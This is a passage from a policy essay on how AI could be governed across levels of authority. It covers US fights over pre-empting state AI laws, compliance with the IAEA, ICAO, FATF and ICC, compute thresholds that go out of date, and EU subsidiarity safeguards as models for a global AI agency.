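Congress first came close to pre-empting state AI laws in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. Senators tried tying a weaker version to federal broadband money, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

President Trump tried another route in December 2025, when he signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that the administration considered too burdensome, and threatened states that had such laws with the loss of some broadband funding.

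The order could not cancel SB 53. Federal law overrides state law under the American constitution, but a president cannot write a statute alone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, in effect applying the rule of conferral to the federal government. EPIC has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

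In June 2026, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a more balanced proposal, the 269-page Great American AI Act. The draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In exchange, it would displace state laws on AI development for three years.

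Labour unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, and a dispute over Colorado's AI law had reached the courts. In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard could follow. In early December 2026, SB 53 was still in force, and developers were preparing for the New York and Illinois laws to take effect on 1 January.

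### Whether differing rules cost more than they teach

Supporters of pre-emption say that fifty sets of rules would waste money and slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. The cost depends on how the rules differ. A 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents conflicts very little with California's 15-day deadline, because a developer that meets the first also meets the second. Separate forms and audits cost more. If each state required its own $20,000 bias report on hiring tools, a company selling in all fifty would pay $1 million. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a business with ten employees might have to close.

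The complaint that state laws create a patchwork is weakest for the laws the federal debate has concentrated on, because they cover only a few rich developers and largely copy one another. It is more convincing for laws on how businesses use AI, which can apply to thousands of small firms.

Democratic accountability is another argument for federal law. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state may in effect set the rules for everybody. Texans could end up subject to rules made by California legislators they can't vote for. This is also a spillover, but it comes from a strict rule instead of a lax one.

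Defenders of state laws answer that Congress has had years to act and has not. California's frontier AI law was in force while federal legislators were still arguing, and when one state acts first, other states can copy what works. New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added audits.

However, frontier models are a poor subject for this kind of experiment. If Illinois requires an audit of a model and California does not, people in both states still use the same audited model, so researchers cannot compare accident rates in the two states to see whether the audit helped. They could learn much more by comparing states with different rules for AI in hospitals or hiring, where the effects are local. States can still find out whether auditing a frontier model is practical and what it costs, which would be useful to Congress.

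The two tests of subsidiarity do not bind Congress, but the federal proposals would fare differently under them. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with comparable federal ones, so it could pass the added-value test only if the aim was less regulation. The 2026 draft would replace state rules with federal audits, so its supporters could argue that the federal government would regulate better than the states.

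That draft also draws a line much like Europe's. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the pre-emption covers state laws related to AI development. If courts read that narrowly, SB 53 would lose much of its force, but a state could still regulate how employers use hiring tools. Many rules concern both development and use, however. A law that requires developers to test their models for bias regulates development to protect job applicants, and lawyers would argue about whether it belongs to the federal government or the states.

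Congress could instead set a federal minimum and let states require more, or displace state laws only after federal inspectors had started work. California's SB 53 already leaves room for cooperation, because the state can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard. But the law also stops cities in California from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, evidently because legislators thought a patchwork of local rules would be harmful.

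### What a global body could copy

The split between regulating models and regulating their uses would transfer fairly well to the global level. Europe has adopted it and an American draft comes close, even though the two systems have very different constitutions. A global body could set standards for the most powerful models and leave their use in hiring, schools and hospitals to nations. It would need a rule for products that combine a model and a use, such as a hiring tool built by the model's own developer. It could adopt the European procedure, in which the local authority can ask the higher one to act and must get an answer within a fixed time.

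Europe's missed deadline suggests that many countries might lack the capacity to enforce a global standard. If UN members reported contact points at the same rate as the European states, only about 57 of 193 would have done so seven months after the deadline. The real number would probably be lower, since most countries have less money and fewer officials than the European ones. A global body that relied on national inspectors would need to pay for some of them, starting well before the rules applied.

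A global body could also let some states regulate first, as California did. It would lose little by waiting to see what a Californian framework or an Illinois audit achieved before writing its own standard, unless a dangerous model might appear in the meantime.

Other features would be much harder to reproduce globally. If a member state refuses to name an AI authority, the Commission can take it to the Union's Court of Justice, which can eventually order it to pay fines. American courts decide whether a federal law displaces a state one, and states normally obey. These courts also protect the lower level. A state can challenge an order from Washington in court without seceding, whereas a government that objected to a global agency might have no impartial court to turn to and could stop cooperating instead.

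The Union's power over American developers comes from its market of about 450 million people. A global body would have no market of its own and would have to persuade its members to close theirs. The Union's member states also share a budget, a parliament and decades of law, so they would lose far more by leaving it than by leaving a new AI agency.

Neither system offers much guidance on military AI. The EU AI Act leaves national security to each member state, and in the United States the federal government held that power long before AI existed. A halt to superintelligence would also have to cover military work among rival countries.

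European officials do not think regulation at the EU level is enough either. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in November that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack are often international and likely to happen again. She is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Ursula von der Leyen hopes the new Congress will be more willing to discuss them, though she expects this to take time.

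## How far states comply with existing world bodies

Unlike the European Union's court, the world bodies that AI proposals copy cannot fine a government that disobeys, but states obey some of them anyway. The four most common models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Criminal Court (ICC) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. All four leave most authority with national governments, but they differ greatly in what a government loses by breaking the rules.

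### Nuclear inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Its other members promise not to make nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. These are the inspections, accounts, cameras and seals that the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each state still decides whether to have nuclear power. It also licenses and guards its own plants and keeps the accounts that the inspectors check. The agency cannot close a plant or seize uranium.

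Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency verify the declaration. Inspectors can still miss a secret site, as they did in Iraq before 1991. In 1997 the agency therefore introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

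In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA, which provide its main form of inspection, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 182 states (41 per cent). For another 92, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. It drew no conclusion about the remaining 15, which use an outdated exemption for states with little or no nuclear material. Few of the 107 states in these last two groups are likely to be cheating, but the agency could not give full assurance about them.

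To check whether states were complying with nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 field checks, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The five nuclear powers have much lighter inspection terms. They choose which facilities to offer for inspection and can withdraw nuclear material from it. An AI agency with the same structure would barely inspect AI facilities in California, though it would inspect those in Kenya thoroughly.

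When a state breaks its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the agency's 35-member board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, can veto a response.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency took effect in April 1992. Inspectors soon found that the plutonium it had declared did not match their measurements, which suggested that it had more. North Korea refused to let them into two suspected waste sites, and on 1 April 1993 the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council. According to the United Nations, the Council only invited North Korea to comply, and China and Pakistan abstained.

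Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for new reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme and oil deliveries stopped. According to the IAEA, North Korea began cutting the seals on 22 December 2002 and ordered the inspectors out five days later. In January 2003 it became the first state to announce its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, according to the International Peace Institute (2010).

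Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found the discrepancy in North Korea's nuclear declaration more than a decade before the country's first nuclear test. The main failure came afterwards, when governments could not agree on a response that would change North Korea's mind. The IAEA has had no inspectors there since 2009 and relies largely on satellite images. In November 2026 it reported that another extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant looked complete from the outside, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

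Iran has stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but keeps inspectors out of most of its facilities. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, nearly three years after the United States left a 2015 deal that limited Iran's programme in return for sanctions relief. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. In July, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law.

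Inspectors returned for a while, and by November 2025 they had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). But on 20 November the IAEA's board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran cancelled the inspection arrangement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) records that 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities escaped damage in June 2025, but by June 2026 inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power station. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported the same for the quarter before the board's November meeting.

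The International Atomic Energy Agency should check highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's for 17 months. Before the attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for perhaps ten bombs if enriched further. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also worried that others might misuse information about its programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning.

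Iran was withholding access from inspectors long before anyone bombed it, so the attacks do not explain all of its conduct. But a government has less reason to show inspectors where its uranium is if it thinks the information will guide the next attack. The draft agreement to halt superintelligence would have the same problem, because it relies on states to declare where their AI facilities are and allows military strikes on those facilities as a last resort.

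The Security Council has become less able to monitor compliance with its own sanctions. Its sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025. A year later, 11 of its 15 members voted to keep a panel of experts monitoring them, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution. Russia had also used its veto to end the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024, according to the Associated Press article *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The sanctions remain law, but no UN panel investigates who is breaking them.

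A state can also return to good standing. Fares (2026) reports in *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* that the IAEA's board removed Syria's non-compliance from its agenda in September 2026, after 15 years. The government that had obstructed the inspectors fell in December 2024, so the change of rulers probably did more to resolve the case than the agency's pressure.

### Aviation standards and landing rights

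ICAO's 193 member states agree on standards for matters such as pilot training and aircraft maintenance, but ICAO cannot ground an aircraft. Each state writes the standards into its own law, licenses its own airlines and punishes offenders.

The 1944 Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, lets a state depart from a standard it finds impracticable. Under Article 38, the state must notify ICAO of the difference so that other governments know about it. This leaves the decision with the state while protecting people elsewhere, which is close to what subsidiarity requires. However, many states don't report all their differences, so a state that has filed no notice may still not meet the standard.

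ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999. A state's score is the percentage of relevant audit questions it answers satisfactorily. In the mid-2020s the average was roughly 70 per cent. States did best on airworthiness, at a little over 80 per cent, and worst on accident investigation, at less than 60. These scores measure how well governments supervise aviation, not how safe flights are.

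Many of the gaps in compliance arise because a government has too few trained inspectors. This fits with what the American lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in 1993, that states usually break treaties because the rules are unclear or they lack the means to comply, and only occasionally because they choose to cheat. If this is also true of AI, a global body would achieve more by training regulators than by threatening governments.

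When a government doesn't improve, other states can enforce the standards, because foreign airlines need their permission to land. In 2015, after ICAO auditors found serious faults in Thailand's oversight, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand rechecked its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017. In May 2021 the American regulator downgraded Mexico's safety rating, which kept Mexican airlines from opening new routes to the United States until September 2023. In both cases the airlines had a strong commercial reason to want their government to comply.

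This pressure is weaker against a large country that has already lost access. After Western governments imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia let its airlines keep hundreds of leased foreign aircraft and register them in Russia. ICAO published a safety warning, but the airlines kept flying the aircraft inside Russia and to countries that still admitted them.

### Public lists against money laundering

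FATF influences even more countries without any treaty. The G7 founded it in 1989, and it now has 40 members, including two regional organisations. Through regional partner bodies, more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its 40 recommendations, such as making banks check who their customers are. National governments write the laws, supervise the banks and prosecute the criminals. FATF sets the standards and organises reviews in which officials from other countries examine a government's laws and results.

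FATF also publishes two lists of countries. Those on the "grey list" have agreed to correct serious weaknesses under closer monitoring. FATF asks governments to take special precautions or countermeasures against those on the "black list", which has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar in recent years. FATF imposes no penalty of its own on a grey-listed country, but foreign banks may check its payments more carefully, charge more or stop doing business there.

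By 2025 FATF had publicly named more than 110 countries and territories and removed more than 80 of them after reforms. In 2022 it reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 per cent a decade earlier, but that countries had much less success putting them into practice. A parliament can pass a law to get its country off the grey list, but convicting money launderers also requires skilled police and honest courts.

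Researchers disagree about how much listing costs a country. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of a country's annual output, or $3.8 billion for an economy of $50 billion. A 2016 study of payment messages between banks found a smaller effect, with listed countries receiving up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad but sending no fewer. A 2017 study found no general effect on capital flows. The effect is hard to measure partly because listed countries often have other problems that would drive investors away anyway.

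Listing could change policy even if its average cost is small, because governments and banks may act out of fear of losing business. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to pass laws against financing terrorism.

Poorer countries complain that they carry most of the burden. They appear on the grey list more often, have fewer officials to make the required reforms, and mostly had no part in writing the recommendations. South Africa is the only full member from sub-Saharan Africa. When foreign banks withdraw, migrants may struggle to send money home and charities to pay their staff. Financial centres such as London and New York handle far more dirty money than most listed countries could, but neither Britain nor the United States has been on the list.

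The American case supports the complaint that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is lenient with powerful countries. In 2016, FATF reviewers gave the United States the lowest mark for its rules on revealing who owns companies. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the mark in 2024. A year later, the Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report, but the United States stayed off FATF's "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring.

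FATF tried to respond in October 2024 by changing its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors, and it said it would give the least developed countries more time. It had already listed some wealthier places, including the United Arab Emirates from 2022 to 2024. But an AI body that copied FATF could easily repeat the original problem. It might list Togo for having no AI inspectors while giving a good mark to a country with an excellent regulator and several dangerous models.

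### Complementarity at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) prosecutes individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Under the rule of complementarity, it may take a case only if no state with jurisdiction is genuinely dealing with it. Article 17 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, leaves a case with a state that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so properly. A state is unwilling if, for example, it holds a sham trial to protect the suspect. It is unable if its justice system has collapsed or it cannot obtain the suspect or the evidence.

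Complementarity resembles the insufficiency test, but the court applies it one case at a time. The judges decide whether a state has done enough, and the state can challenge their jurisdiction and appeal. A state that is doing nothing cannot rely on Article 17, whatever its reasons.

More than 1,100 people died in violence after Kenya's 2007 election. In 2011 the government asked the International Criminal Court to leave the cases to Kenya, which was reforming its courts and promised investigations. The judges refused. To keep a case, a state has to be investigating the same suspects for substantially the same conduct, and the judges saw too little evidence that Kenya was doing so. Two of the suspects, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, then won election as president and deputy president. The prosecutor dropped the case against Kenyatta in 2014, complaining that the government had withheld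 evidence, and the judges ended Ruto's trial in 2016 after witnesses changed their stories or withdrew.

The International Criminal Court let Libya try Abdullah al-Senussi, the former intelligence chief, but not Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the former ruler's son, partly because a militia was holding Gaddafi and the government could not get him transferred. So a judgement that a state is "unable" to try a case can depend more on one suspect's circumstances than on the general quality of the state's courts.

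The threat of intervention can also encourage a state to act. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor kept Colombia under preliminary examination for 17 years and closed the examination in 2021, after Colombia had set up its own tribunal for crimes committed during its civil war. The court was only partly responsible, since other factors, especially the 2016 peace agreement, also influenced Colombia.

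The International Criminal Court has no police and depends on states to arrest suspects. By 2025 its judges had issued about 60 arrest warrants, and roughly half of the people named were still free. Mongolia, a member, received Russian President Vladimir Putin in 2024 despite a warrant for his arrest. Hungary did the same for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in 2025, and announced during his visit that it would leave the court. The judges found that both countries had broken their obligations, but could only report them to the other members.

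About 125 states had joined the International Criminal Court by 2025, but the United States, China, Russia and India had not. Israel, also a non-member, denies that the court has jurisdiction and says its own legal system can investigate its conduct. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges. African governments have long objected that the court concentrated on their continent, since every trial in its first two decades concerned crimes committed there. Some of those governments had asked the court to investigate, but powerful states have still found it much easier to avoid its jurisdiction.

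Complementarity could suit investigations of AI disasters. Suppose criminals use a company's leaked model to shut down hospitals in ten countries. A global tribunal could leave the case to the company's home state unless that state protected the company or had no competent investigators. But the rule normally applies after the harm, when the model may be impossible to recall. To prevent a leak, a global body would have to judge whether a state could control its developers, which is closer to an ICAO audit than a criminal trial.

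### What makes compliance more likely

Judging by the four bodies, states seem more likely to comply when others can see what they are doing, when their companies need access to something abroad, and when the strongest states agree.

| Body | Private interest in access | Can others see violations? | Agreement among the strongest states |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Strong for nuclear power, weak for weapons | Usually at declared sites, less often elsewhere | Strong on stopping new nuclear powers in the past, now much weaker |
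| ICAO | Strong, because airlines need landing rights | Mostly, through audits and inspections of aircraft | Strong on safety, weaker in political disputes |
| FATF | Strong, because banks need foreign partners | Laws are easy to check, results much harder | Strong among the main financial centres |
| ICC | Almost none | Crimes are often visible, but responsibility is hard to prove | Weak, because several great powers stay outside |

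Four cases cannot show which condition matters most, because the conditions tend to occur together. Compliance can also be high because a rule requires little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often sign treaties requiring only what they would have done anyway. Safe flying is in almost every government's interest, whereas giving up a nuclear weapon or handing over a president is a sacrifice. Compliance with ICAO is therefore weak evidence that states would obey a rule to stop training their best AI models.

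### Access to chips and customers

Commercial interest is a promising source of pressure on AI developers. They want foreign customers, and most need chips, rented computing power and insurance. If uncertified developers lost access to these, they would press their governments to meet a common standard, as Mexican airlines had reason to do. Suppliers and regulators could concentrate on the few frontier developers.

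But having few developers also makes each one more valuable to its home state. A government can let one weak airline lose its foreign routes without endangering national defence, but it is less likely to sacrifice its only frontier developer, especially if its armed forces use the company's models. The pressure also depends on who controls access. The United States can deny advanced chips to most countries, but no global body can deny it the chips that American companies design. Denying access also puts little pressure on developers that publish their models for anyone to download.

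### What inspectors could see

Nuclear material is easier to monitor than software because people have to mine, enrich and store it. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium cannot be copied. The weights of a large model may take up a terabyte, which a connection carrying a billion bits a second can copy in about two and a quarter hours. A monthly inspection could therefore miss a hundred copies even if it found the original untouched.

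Eoin McNamara of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs similarly argues that sophisticated nuclear weapons are hard to reproduce, while many AI technologies are easy to copy once somebody has paid to develop them. He also notes that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments have kept tight control of nuclear weapons.

Inspectors could still monitor large data centres, as supporters of direct control propose. But they would need continued access, which a government can quickly end, as Iran has done.

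Visible non-compliance also has to lead to a response. Inspectors discovered North Korea's discrepancy in 1992, and FATF reviewers once publicly gave the United States their lowest mark on company ownership. A global AI body could publish equally clear findings about a powerful state without anything changing.

### Agreement between rival powers

Rival states can still reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War because both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States and China could find a similar shared interest in keeping the most dangerous AI models from terrorists, criminals and smaller states. Their planned incident channel is a modest step toward such cooperation.

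However, the treaty set few firm limits on the weapons of the countries that led the arms race. It committed them to negotiate on disarmament but set no deadline, and they have kept their arsenals. A similar agreement on AI would leave American and Chinese companies free to build the most capable models while restricting everyone else. That might reduce theft and misuse, but it would do little about the risk of an accident at a leading developer, which most worries supporters of direct control.

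To address that danger, the two countries would have to accept inspections that the nuclear powers have never accepted from the IAEA. The best precedents are the nuclear powers' arms control treaties with each other. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia each allowed up to 18 inspections a year of their long-range nuclear forces. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Rival powers can therefore verify limits on each other for years without a world agency, but only while both are willing.

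Agreement among strong states may also come too slowly. McNamara points out that governments took about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty and bring it into force. They had that much time partly because few countries could build a bomb. If criminals can download a model about as capable as the best closed ones within a year, an agreement between two governments will cover much less of the danger by the time it takes effect.

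## Whether a global AI body could be kept within its powers

When a treaty divides authority, somebody has to decide where the higher body's powers end, and whoever decides can expand those powers or reduce them to nothing. Suppose a charter lets a global agency regulate models that could cause a catastrophe. If the agency interprets those words, it could claim authority over a model that ranks job applicants, because somebody might adapt it to plan cyberattacks. But a government allowed to interpret them for itself could declare that its own leading developer has no such model. Governments could ask a court to decide, but they would still have to choose its judges and obey its rulings.

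*Varieties of European Subsidiarity* (Walzenbach and Alleweldt, 2021) points out that the EU itself formulates the aims on which the subsidiarity test depends. A global AI agency that drafted its own programme would have the same advantage, because its members could argue only about who should pursue the aims it had chosen.

### Thresholds that go out of date

AI makes the difficulty worse because any fixed boundary soon stops matching the danger. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶ training operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer.

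In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous forum writer called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may still exceed 10²⁶. The worry is still reasonable, because satellites can miss a data centre large enough to perform 10²⁶ operations within a year.

People in the industry do not agree on where the frontier is. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ operations was about 100 times below the level of leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure a few days later implies that many of Anthropic's models were less than ten times above that threshold.

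A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Many of those will be ordinary by then. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) therefore argues that the legal definition of frontier AI has to change with the technology.

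Somebody also has to decide which computing operations count towards the treaty's threshold. When European officials drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, took 90 to 99 per cent of the computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on later training and on data generated by other models, which the rules often leave out. An agency that began to count this computation could bring dozens of models under its authority without changing the threshold.

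OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems, so a developer could make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. A treaty based on loss would need revision too.

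### The power to move the line

If a threshold has to change, whoever can change it has real power over developers and states. The European Union gave this power to the Commission. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend that number when technology makes it necessary, using a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the same category if its capabilities are equivalent.

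The European Parliament or the Council, where national ministers sit, can block a new threshold within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Either can also revoke the Commission's power, which otherwise renews automatically every five years. But blocking takes a majority of all members of the Parliament or a large majority of governments, so the threshold takes effect if nobody organises against it. National parliaments have no formal say, because their objection procedure covers only draft laws. Granat reports in *Subsidiarity as a Principle of EU Governance* that when the Union regulated tobacco, some of them complained that they could not judge a proposal that left so much to later delegated acts.

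Changing the threshold has fairly low stakes in Europe, where developers of models above it face extra duties. Under the draft agreement to halt superintelligence, the same kind of change could make a lawful training run a prohibited one.

A treaty could limit how far the agency may move the threshold each year, but an agency allowed to lower it tenfold each year could still take it from 10²⁶ operations to 10²² in four years, and would then be supervising university laboratories. The treaty would therefore also need a floor that only the members could change. Some dangerous models might eventually fall below that floor, and the members would have to accept this to keep the limit firm.

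The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has different rules for tightening existing controls and adding new ones. Its members can speed up cuts in chemicals already on its list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the new schedule binds all members, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could likewise let a vote lower the threshold at which training is regulated, but require each state's consent before the agency regulated something new, such as research. That would allow routine updates and still stop the most serious kind of competence creep.

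### The parliaments' objection procedure

The European Union has the most developed procedure for identifying when a higher body oversteps its powers. Each of the 27 national parliaments has two votes, one for each chamber where there are two, making 54 in all. After the Commission sends them a draft law, they have eight weeks to object that it breaches subsidiarity.

If the objections reach 18 votes, a third of the total, the Commission must review the draft under what is called the "yellow card". The threshold for police and criminal justice is a quarter, or 14 votes. After the review, the Commission may keep the draft unchanged if it gives reasons. If the objections reach a majority, 28 votes, and the Commission persists, the European Parliament and the Council must consider the complaint before going further. Either can then stop the law, the Parliament by a majority of votes cast and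 the Council by 55 per cent of its members. National parliaments have never triggered this "orange card".

They have triggered the yellow card three times:

- In May 2012, 12 of the 40 parliaments and chambers objected to a proposal on the right to strike, known as Monti II. The Commission withdrew it but denied any breach of subsidiarity.
- In October 2013, 14 chambers from 11 countries objected to a European Public Prosecutor's Office. The Commission kept the proposal, and 20 member states went ahead with the office in 2017 without the others.
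- In May 2016, 14 chambers from 11 countries objected to new rules on workers whom employers send abroad. The Commission replied that the subject was transnational by definition, and the law passed in 2018.

Granat reports that the Commission dropped Monti II because it might not have found enough support in the European Parliament and the Council. So the national parliaments' one apparent victory may have been over a proposal that was already failing.

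National parliaments also use the procedure less than they did. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) counts 14 objections in 2024, down from a peak of 84 in 2013. Sweden's parliament sent six of the 14, and only eight of 39 chambers sent any. The most contested proposal, on company taxation, drew objections worth six votes, a third of what a yellow card requires. The year 2024 was quiet because a new Commission was taking office, but no proposal drew more than three objections in 2023 either.

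### The court's record

A member state can also ask the Union's Court of Justice to annul a law for breaching subsidiarity. A 2021 European Parliament working paper found that the court had never annulled a law on that ground. Granat counted fewer than twenty cases since the Maastricht Treaty in which the argument had played any part.

Poland's challenge to a ban on menthol cigarettes shows why these cases are hard to win. Poland argued that people smoked menthol cigarettes mainly in three countries, whose governments could protect their health. But the Union aimed to remove obstacles to trade in tobacco as well as protect health. The judges held that the two aims depended on each other, and no state can remove obstacles to trade across the whole Union by itself. The advocate general, who advised the court on the case, called the law's statement on subsidiarity an "empty formula" but found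 enough reasons elsewhere in the documents. Critics say lawmakers can use such judgments as a guide to drafting, because a law is safe if it contains the right words.

In August 2024, 60 members of the French National Assembly used the procedure to challenge a regulation on asylum, the first such challenge by a national parliament. In June 2026, Advocate General Ćapeta advised the judges to reject it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026). She thought a parliament could use the procedure to argue only about subsidiarity, not about whether the Union had the power to act at all. But she also wanted the court to demand reasons specific to each law, beyond a wish for uniform rules. Her opinion does not bind the judges.

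The court has been stricter about proportionality. In October 2024 it annulled a rule that made lorries on international routes return to their home country every eight weeks. Lawmakers had added the rule during negotiations and could not show that they had enough information to judge its effects, so the court did not have to decide whether the rule was a good one. A court for a global AI agency could likewise annul a new threshold if the agency had no evidence that models near the threshold were dangerous, without replacing the agency's judgement with its own.

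Germany's constitutional court went further, striking down several federal laws, including one on junior professors. It applied a 1994 constitutional amendment that allowed federal laws in many shared fields only if they were necessary for equivalent living conditions or for legal or economic unity. In 2006 another amendment confined this test to certain subjects. The German states were partly responsible for that change, since it needed two-thirds of the votes in the chamber where their governments sit. A strict court can therefore restrain the centre, but politicians may respond by narrowing what the court can review.

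### Real restraint or empty form

Defenders of the European safeguards can say that the number of annulled laws is a poor measure of how well the safeguards work. The Commission has to explain in writing why each proposal belongs at the European level, and officials may abandon weak proposals before publishing them. Most laws also need the support of a large majority of governments. If that many governments vote for a law, few can think it should have been left to national parliaments.

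Critics say the procedure lets parliaments object but doesn't stop the Commission from proceeding anyway. The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) expresses concern that there is little evidence that the Commission significantly changes proposals after objections. National parliaments have asked to lower the threshold to a quarter of the votes. The Commission opposes this and says it would need a treaty change, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

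Portella (2026) makes the harsher charge that the EU has acted beyond its delegated powers for about a decade, partly by treating "European values" as a source of authority. His paper, *Addressing the Irregularities of Subsidiarity in the EU*, was written for the conservative Danube Institute in Budapest and defends Hungary in its disputes with Brussels. A government that had broken the rules would probably make the same complaint. An AI agency would face such complaints too, and without a trusted court nobody could tell which were justified.

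The critics have the better case on the formal procedures, which have stopped very little. But the defenders are right that the ministers' votes are a strong check on the Union. A global agency that copied the yellow card without giving governments similar control over its rules would have only the weaker of these two safeguards.

### The same procedure among 193 states

Suppose every UN member's parliament had two votes on a global AI agency's proposals, and a third of all votes could force a review. There would be 386 votes, so a review would require 129. The United States and China would have four between them. If they both objected, they would need at least 63 other states to join them.

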